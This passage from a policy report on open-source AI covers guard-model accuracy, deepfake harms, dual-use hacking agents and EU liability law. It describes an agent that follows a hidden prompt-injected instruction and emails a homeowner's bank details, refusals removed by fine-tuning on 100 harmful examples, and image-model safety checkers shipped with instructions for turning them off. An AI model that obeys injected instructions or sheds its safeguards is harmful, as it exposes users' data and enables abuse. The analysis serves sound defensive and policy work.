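4. A threshold determines how certain or serious a case must be to count. Many guards produce a probability, and the contractor might flag anything above 0.9. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", which the operator can treat as harmful or harmless.
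5. The application acts on the result. It can block the message, ask the customer to rephrase it, send it to an employee or only log it.

The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), by OpenAI and ROOST, a nonprofit that supports open safety tools, explains how to write such policies. The contractor can change a rule by editing a paragraph, without training anything.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model classified 46.3% of texts correctly under every policy it received, and the smaller one 43.6%. This is a hard test, since a model that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies would score about 44% if its errors were independent. Both models beat gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, which scored 43.2%.

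OpenAI notes that gpt-oss-safeguard is slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. The company uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content a similar internal model should check.

### Why most alarms can be false

A guard can be very accurate and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard detects 95% of harmful requests but also flags 2% of harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are not:

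correct flags = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998

95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

Only about 1 flag in 22 is correct. Harmless requests are so much more common that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces far more flags than catching nearly all of the harmful ones.

If the firm's website assistant gets 500 messages a day, the contractor can expect ten false alarms a day and one correct flag about every two days. How much the false alarms matter depends on what the application does after a flag. A customer who has to rephrase a question loses a few seconds. But a rule that closed an account after one flag would close the accounts of about a third of ordinary customers who sent 20 messages, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

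A second check reduces false alarms. Suppose a slower guard rechecks only the flagged messages, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 5% of the rest. That leaves about 86 correct flags and 100 false alarms, so nearly half of the flags are now correct. However, the two guards together catch 86% of harmful requests, down from 95% with the first guard alone. The gain would also be smaller if both guards tended to misclassify the same messages.

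### Measured error rates

Harmful prompts make up a large part of most test sets, so published results rarely show how a guard performs when harmful requests are rare. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 91.8% precision (the share of flags that are correct) for a small input guard. If only 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%.

| Guard | Source of the test | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Correct flags at 1 harmful request in 1,000 |
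|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | None | 5% | 2% | 1 in 22 |
| HaloGuard input guard | *HaloGuard 2.0* | 9.5% | 4.3% | 1 in 48 |
| Llama Guard 4 | *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* | 38% | 7% | 1 in 114 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | *BELLS-O* | 5.1% | 0.0% of 300 | Unknown |

The same guard can perform very differently on different test sets. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), Llama Guard 4 missed 38% of harmful prompts on one set but 16% on another, where it also flagged 24% of harmless prompts. *RealGuard* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful answers. Both papers present guards that compete with Llama Guard 4.

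Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who have no guard of their own to promote, compared 33 systems in *BELLS-O*. Qwen3Guard's result was among the best, but the comparison left out borderline cases, which are the hardest. Zero false alarms in 300 harmless prompts is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, only about 1 flag in 12 would be correct.

Users can also disguise a request, for example by wrapping it in a story or writing it in code. The typical specialised detector wrongly flagged about half of the harmless prompts that Waibl and colleagues had disguised. One product caught 95.3% of the disguised attacks but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, apparently because it was reacting to the disguise. General models such as GPT-5.4 did better, with a typical false-alarm rate of 14.2%, but they were slower. Results were more encouraging for prompt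 injection, where a detector called PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts.

### An optional component

The main model works just as well without a guard model, so an operator can leave the guard out without retraining anything or needing special skills. Cost is a weak reason for a busy operator to do so, since Waibl and colleagues estimate that Qwen3Guard costs less than one cent per 1,000 prompts when it processes them in batches. But someone still has to install the guard, set its threshold and deal with its alarms.

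Hugging Face's Diffusers library supports an optional Safety Checker that looks for harmful images. Of the 1,141 full models in Wang and colleagues' collection, only 45 included it, and eight of those came with instructions for turning it off. One chat application they found paired a language model that doesn't refuse requests with an image model for sexual content, and its characters included a 17-year-old girl. Guard models will not stop an operator who deliberately builds such a product.

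Guards are still useful where the operator wants them. Tse and colleagues point out that guards prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated users and give developers a starting point. The surveying firm can use a guard to protect itself from visitors to its website, but the guard does not protect other people from the firm.

### Where the output spreads

Websites can remove harmful images no matter how people made them. Two events in spring 2025 tested whether putting pressure on websites reduces deepfake pornography. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for deepfake pornography, closed after a service provider dropped it.

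Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They used activity in each site's other pornography sections to estimate how much deepfake activity there would have been without the two events. Actual deepfake activity was at or above the estimate on all three sites, and posts and requests for new images increased.

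Some of the activity therefore seems to have moved. But on one site the rise began before either event, and the study can't show whether the total across all sites went up or down. The data also end before the law's removal duty for platforms took effect, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three sites were removing images, so the study mostly tested the effect of the threat of enforcement.

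App stores also have influence, especially over closed tools, since people who run ComfyUI at home don't need an app store. Apple threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok from its store over sexualised deepfakes, according to an NBC News report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

### Hacking tools with two uses

Nearly everyone agrees that deepfake pornography of real people is wrong, so a hub can prohibit it outright. Hacking tools are harder to judge because penetration testers also use them, breaking into systems with the owners' permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. Open-source agents such as Strix automate this work. They scan a system, choose a possible weakness, try it and use the result to decide what to do next.

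An attacker would use the same tools as a legitimate security tester and send the model much the same requests. The difference is whether the target's owner has given permission, which a guard model can't verify from the text. A guard strict enough to stop attackers would therefore block many legitimate testers too. An agent's developer could make it refuse any target that the user hasn't shown they own, but in open-source software the user can delete that check.

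Security professionals have argued for decades about whether open tools help attackers or defenders more. François and colleagues quote two officials of the US agency CISA, who wrote in 2024 that most of the security community thinks the tools help defenders more. One reason is that attackers "will get their hands on tools whether or not they are open sourced." Open models also let defenders test their systems without sending confidential code or details of a flaw to an outside company.

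This experience may not fully apply to agents, because an agent supplies some of the skill that a person needs to interpret a traditional scanner's results. Misuse does happen, as in the attempted Strix attack that Zenity blocked. Hosts and developers have most of the practical controls. Hosts can ask customers for proof of authorisation, and developers can give defenders early access, as Z.AI did.

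### How much risk a release adds

People who want more caution point out that nobody can undo a release. Tse and colleagues note that one professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. The developer therefore has to judge the model by the most harmful thing anyone could make it do. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that no widespread catastrophic misuse has occurred so far, but don't take this as evidence of safety. Because nobody systematically tracks these models, people may recognise a dangerous one only after it has spread.

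Others reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people can already do. If people can get the same help from a search engine or a closed model, holding back the weights prevents little harm and loses the benefits of release, including the outside scrutiny and local safeguards that François and colleagues value. In their view, safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model.

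The two sides agree on more than it may seem. Tse and colleagues, who stress that release is irreversible, also accept that a model adds little risk if it only provides what people can already get cheaply and easily elsewhere. They recommend the most demanding tests for open models that surpass the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter tests for those well behind.

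An open model's added risk is best judged against what closed tools let people do, including when their filters fail, as Grok's case suggests they can. A closed image model may be able to produce a realistic nude picture of a named woman, but if its filters block the request, it isn't a substitute for an open model that will produce one. By this standard, an open model much less capable than the best closed ones could still add a lot of risk, because the closed ones have safeguards that it would lose. Lighter tests could miss this, and most evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, still make no systematic comparison at all.

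Small increases in capability can also add up, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If ten open models in a row are each 3% more capable than the last, every release looks minor, but the tenth is 34% more capable than the model before the first. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review this cumulative trend periodically.

The deepfake data are mixed on whether holding back a new model would reduce harm. Uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped in August 2024, when a better open image model, Flux, came out, although Stable Diffusion had been available for two years. By December, 44% of that month's Flux adapters in Hawkins and colleagues' sample were for deepfakes of real people. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump, but it suggests that a new release can add harm even where older tools already allow it. But 4,812 of the models in Wang and colleagues' collection were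 built on early versions of Stable Diffusion, so holding back Flux would not have affected them.

The answer can also differ by type of harm. Deepfakes already cause widespread harm, and one person with a gaming GPU can make them. Biological weapons could do far more harm, but the evidence so far consists of tests like OpenAI's, which compared gpt-oss with models that people could already use. A developer could reasonably publish a language model that adds little to what is already available, but hold back an image model that anyone can adapt to a classmate's face with 20 photos.

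## Who answers for harm: law, licences and duties along the chain

Many people contribute to an application made from open-source parts. When it harms someone, the law has to decide which of them should pay.

Suppose the surveying firm is in the EU and puts an agent on its website to answer homeowners' questions about their surveys. The contractor builds it from a copy of Flint that a stranger fine-tuned on legal documents, using vLLM as the server and OpenClaw as the wrapper. The agent receives a message containing a hidden instruction, follows it, and emails a homeowner's address and bank details to the sender, who takes €5,000 from the homeowner's account.

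Several people may have made the theft easier. The stranger's fine-tuning may have made the model less cautious, OpenClaw's maintainers left its sandbox off by default, and the contractor let the agent both read customer files and send email. The thief is the obvious person to sue, but the homeowner will probably never learn who it was.

The table shows who would probably have duties under four EU laws. The third column assumes that the agent destroyed the homeowner's files instead of leaking them.

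| | Privacy law: the leak | Product liability: destroyed files | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint's developer | Probably not liable | Liable only if it supplied Flint commercially | Copyright policy and summary of training data, at least | Depends on whether it supplies Flint commercially |
| Stranger who fine-tuned Flint | Probably not liable | Not liable if it was a hobby | None | None |
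| Maintainers of vLLM and OpenClaw | Probably not liable | Not liable if non-commercial | Few or none | Light duties for their foundations |
| Contractor | Perhaps liable | Liable | Some, if it sells the agent under its own name | Full duties, if it sells the agent as a product |
| Surveying firm | Liable if its security was poor | Perhaps liable | Must make clear that visitors are talking to an AI | Probably none |

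### Compensation for the homeowner

The homeowner's best claim is against the firm. The firm decides why and how it uses its customers' data, which makes it the "controller" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A controller that breaks the GDPR must compensate people for the damage it causes, including distress, unless it proves it was in no way responsible. Letting an agent read bank details and send email unchecked could well count as poor security. The contractor may also be liable if it handled the data for the firm.

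The other contributors never had the homeowner's data, so the GDPR probably doesn't apply to them. When someone runs a model privately, its developer can't see misuse and also isn't exposed to this kind of claim.

Product liability law can reach further along the chain. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if nobody was careless. But it provides compensation only for death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive's recitals, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* (2024), distinguish destroyed data from leaked data and state that privacy breaches and purely financial losses do not create liability on their own. The homeowner therefore can't use the directive to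 recover the €5,000.

The result changes if the agent destroys something. Suppose the homeowner had given it access to an online folder of house plans, and the hidden instruction made it delete the family photos stored there. If no backup exists, the homeowner can claim for the loss. The contractor sold the agent, so it is the manufacturer. The firm had the agent made and presents it as its own, so it may count as a manufacturer too. Either could have to pay the full amount and then try to recover a share from the other. Under the directive, they wouldn't owe less because the attacker contributed to the damage.

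If the defect was in OpenClaw, the contractor would still have to pay. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for defects in the software, but the original authors are not. Supplying software is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security or compatibility. Putting code on a public repository is not commercial by itself, and neither, in principle, is supply by a nonprofit. A start-up that sold a supported version of vLLM could therefore be liable for a defect that volunteers would not have to pay for.

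Flint is a harder case. Its developer may give the model away to attract customers to a paid service, and courts will have to decide whether that is a commercial activity. The directive counts AI systems as software, but a file of weights can't do anything without other programs, so a court may also have to decide whether the file is a product.

A homeowner who can't inspect the agent would normally find it difficult to prove a defect. The directive lets a court order the contractor to disclose evidence and requires the court to presume a defect if the contractor refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the homeowner shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. But the contractor only has to disclose evidence it has, and it is unclear how a court would treat a contractor that never turned on logging.

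### What the AI Act requires of open tools

The EU's AI Act works mainly through regulators and fines, and gives the homeowner no separate right to compensation. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the Act's four exemptions for open source: one for AI systems, one for tools and components, and two for models.

The exemption for systems, in Article 2(12), does not cover high-risk systems, prohibited ones, or those with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots and image generators. *The EU AI Act* (2024), by the international law firm Orrick, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". The surveying firm's agent talks to the public, so the firm must make sure visitors know they are dealing with an AI, even if every part of the agent is open source.

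Suppose the firm starts using the agent to rank job applicants, which the Act treats as high-risk. Because this changes the agent's purpose, the firm takes on the duties of a high-risk provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*. Article 25(4) then requires it to make written agreements with its suppliers about the information, access and help it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, including vLLM and OpenClaw, are exempt. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to publish documentation such as model cards.

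The exemption for tools does not cover general-purpose models, so Flint's developer would need an agreement with the firm. This requirement will be hard to apply to a model that anyone can download, because the developer may not know that the firm exists and can hardly negotiate with thousands of such firms.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Developers of general-purpose models must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Those outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's guidelines (2025), open-source developers are exempt from documenting the model and appointing a representative, but not from the copyright policy or the summary. They lose the exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

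A model also doesn't qualify if its licence bans commercial use or, like Meta's Llama licences, requires permission above a certain number of users. However, the guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights.

Uploading a model to a hub doesn't make the hub its provider. When a group of volunteers trains a model together, the provider is usually whoever coordinates them. This gives regulators someone to contact about a training run spread over the internet, if the group has a coordinator.

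A person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Suppose Flint's developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, and the stranger fine-tuned it on 20 million tokens of legal text. The number of weights is the same in both cases, so the ratio of computing is roughly the ratio of tokens:

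20 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.0000013

The stranger would have needed about 250,000 times as much text to reach one third of the computing used to train the original model. If a modifier can't find out or estimate that original amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and expects more to do so as people use more computing for them.

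The compute used to modify a model shows how much someone has trained it, but little about what happened to its safeguards. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals by training it on 100 harmful examples, which takes far less compute than any of these thresholds. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so the Commission could argue that a small but dangerous modification counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* states that the guidelines aren't legally binding, but they guide enforcement, which began in August 2026. A low threshold would also cover the contractor's 1,600 examples about office contracts. Even above the threshold, a modifier has to document only the modification and the data used for it, unless the original model posed a systemic risk.

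### What changed in 2026

Amendments to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product. The firm with the job-ranking agent would therefore have another year before most of the rules for that agent applied. The amendments did not postpone the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI.

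The amendments left the exemption for open-source systems unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But they added two prohibitions that the exemption doesn't cover, one on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and one on systems that make child abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

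A supplier breaks the new rules if the system's purpose is to make such images. It also breaks them if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly make the images "without requiring significant technical modification". Much may depend on how courts read that phrase, for example whether they consider training an adapter on 20 photos a significant modification.

The rules apply much more clearly to a commercial "nudifier" app than to an adapter uploaded by a hobbyist. They cover systems, and an adapter is only part of a system. Supplying something "on the market" also has to happen in the course of a commercial activity. The ban on using such a system doesn't apply to personal, non-professional use, so someone who makes deepfakes at home would have to be prosecuted under other laws.

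### Security duties and the open-source steward

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for products with digital elements. According to Fermigier's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), published on a French site for free-software users, these include software but not web services. The surveying firm only runs its agent on a website, so it probably has no duties under this law. The contractor probably counts as a manufacturer if it sells the same agent to other firms to install.

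Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of it. For a flaw, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

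That last deadline suits an ordinary bug better than prompt injection, which nobody knows how to fix completely. The contractor could remove the agent's email tool and treat that as the fix, but the model would still follow hidden instructions.

The law creates a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use but are not its manufacturer. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts vLLM, and the OpenClaw Foundation look like stewards. A steward must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but does not face the law's fines. It must also report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that it helps develop the software.

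It is less clear when stewards must start reporting. ENISA gives the September date for manufacturers but no separate date for stewards. Most of the law's other duties begin on 11 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Given this uncertainty, a cautious foundation would start reporting now.

Free-software developers had feared that the law would treat volunteers like companies. Fermigier reports that the final text, and guidance the Commission published in July, exempt individual contributors and projects that earn no money. But the EU still has no scheme for certifying the security of free software, so manufacturers have to check each open component themselves. A bill of materials would at least tell them which components they use.

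### The United States, Britain and China

A homeowner in the United States would have to rely mainly on state law and general negligence rules. The draft SAFE AI Act in Congress would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reported in December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. This seems close to the surveying firm's case, where nobody there wanted the agent to send the bank details. But a court would have to decide whether the developer was the company that trained Flint, the stranger who fine-tuned it or the contractor who built the agent.

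California's AB 853, passed in 2025, places duties on hubs. From January 2027, a site that offers generative AI systems for download may not knowingly offer one that fails to label its output in the way the state's transparency law sets out. But Tse and colleagues note that users can remove such labelling from an open model. A hub can therefore check the version it offers, but not what people do with their copies. The labels are meant to show where images, video and sound came from, so they wouldn't help the victim of a data leak.

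British lawmakers have targeted the tools themselves in one narrow area. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to generate child abuse images. Such an offence can apply to a hobbyist who uploads an adapter, whether or not they charge for it. It also lets police act before anyone has generated an image. Legislators can target such a tool because it has no legitimate use, unlike vLLM or a general image model.

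China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents. According to AsiaOne, they would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. If Flint came from a Chinese company, the draft would not affect copies already on the hubs. It could delay a future release, but it does not address compensation for victims.

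### Licences and their limits

Licences also divide responsibility, mostly by excluding liability. The MIT and Apache licences provide software "as is", without warranty, and disclaim liability for damage. If the surveying firm lost money because of a bug in vLLM, these terms would make it very hard to recover the loss from vLLM's contributors. But the homeowner never accepted the licence, and a contract term cannot limit a victim's rights under the Product Liability Directive.

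Other licences try to prevent harm by restricting what people may do with a model. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that almost all such licences include clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. In January 2024, RAIL licences covered 24.0% of licensed model repositories on Hugging Face, partly because of the image model Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) later put their share of models at 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary open-source licences. RAIL's share seems to have fallen, though the two studies may have counted differently.

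Breaking a licence has consequences only if the developer finds out and acts. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited military use. A developer may be even less likely to notice a small firm breaking its terms.

Hubs can enforce these terms more easily, though not always fairly. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, including one for imitating his singing. Its staff explained one removal by citing a section of the underlying project's licence. The company at first hid details of the removal request and revealed some only after journalists reported on the research. A clause meant to prevent abuse can also give a hub a reason to remove satire.

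Licence restrictions often disappear as people build on a model, as Laufer and colleagues found for derived models on Hugging Face. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) also examined applications. They searched GitHub for code that used any of 9,112 popular models, checked that the code called the model, and compared the licences. By their count, 35.5% of the 362,424 links between a model and an application broke the model's licence. Only 0.4% of applications that used a model with a special machine-learning licence kept that kind of licence.

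The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one reads the licences. On the same data, a compatibility table from the EU gives conflicts in 3.2% of links, and a table from an earlier study gives 1.1%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that these tables were made for ordinary software and miss the terms found in model licences. In their reading, those licences require an application to pass on the model's restrictions even if the application's own code has a different licence.

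That reading is reasonable when an application includes the weights. But many programs only download a model when they start, and a court might not count that as redistribution. The study checked whether an application's code used the model, not whether the application included the weights, so the true rate of violations could be well below 35.5%. This doesn't affect the finding that restrictions rarely appear in an application's licence. Most of the conflicts seem to result from carelessness, since choosing a different licence for the application would resolve 86.4% of them.

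Suppose Flint's licence prohibited automated legal advice, and the stranger published the fine-tuned copy under the MIT licence. The stranger can't give away rights that belong to Flint's developer, so the surveying firm could be breaching Flint's licence without ever having seen it.

### Theories of divided responsibility

Philosophers have long discussed the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible for it. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) applies this problem to AI systems that depend on several organisations supplying data and services to one another. Each organisation can see its immediate suppliers and customers but little beyond them, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". A court that looks at only one organisation may miss how the harm came about.

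They were mainly concerned with services, where data keeps moving between companies. Suppliers of downloaded software can see even less of the chain, because they may not know who their users are. SentinelLABS describes a similar mismatch on open servers, which it calls "governance inversion".

Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, including some who worked on open-source projects, for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*. Many didn't think it was their job to answer questions about harm, because they wrote only one module and expected the person before or after them to deal with the consequences. Dividing software into modules lets an engineer work on one part without understanding the rest, and can make responsibility seem just as easy to divide.

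LiteLLM's maintainers left it to operators to set a master key, and 191 operators never did. Interviews with 27 people help explain why such a gap can remain even when everyone has done what they consider their own job, though they can't show how common this attitude is.

### Should toolmakers have duties?

The main argument for placing duties on toolmakers is that they can prevent harm with less effort than operators can. A safer default in LiteLLM could have protected hundreds of gateways at once, whereas educating operators would have meant reaching each one separately. The maintainers also understand the software better than a contractor who installs it once. Some of them work for companies worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so not every project is run by unpaid volunteers.

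Opponents of liability reply that maintainers have no control over what people build. vLLM's contributors could not have known that the contractor would connect a model to bank details and email. If maintainers could be held liable for such decisions, some would stop publishing, and large companies with lawyers would be the most likely to remain. Liability wouldn't stop a determined attacker, since anyone can copy the code and remove a safeguard. Legal paperwork could also take time away from fixing flaws in projects that already struggle to answer security reports.

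EU lawmakers have mostly placed the duties on whoever supplies the software commercially. This protects volunteers and gives companies that use free components a reason to check them. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will also require manufacturers to sell products with secure default settings. The companies behind Ollama and LiteLLM offer paid services or versions alongside their free software, so they may count as manufacturers. If so, leaving a server without a login could become a legal problem for them as well as for their users.

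The approach works less well when the commercial supplier is small. The surveying firm's contractor may be one uninsured person who could not pay a large claim. The Product Liability Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims in such cases but does not require them to. It also lets a small software company agree with its business customers that they will not seek to recover compensation from it, so the customer bears the cost.

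Data leaks are a larger gap. Many attacks on open AI tools are attempts to steal passwords, keys or private records, and the directive covers these losses only if the attack also causes a kind of damage it recognises. A company that sells a badly secured wrapper can therefore escape no-fault liability for one of the most likely harms, while the surveying firm has to answer for the leak under the GDPR. Extending the directive to leaks would put more pressure on commercial toolmakers without affecting volunteers. It would also make a single flaw in a popular product very expensive, because thousands of people could claim for it.
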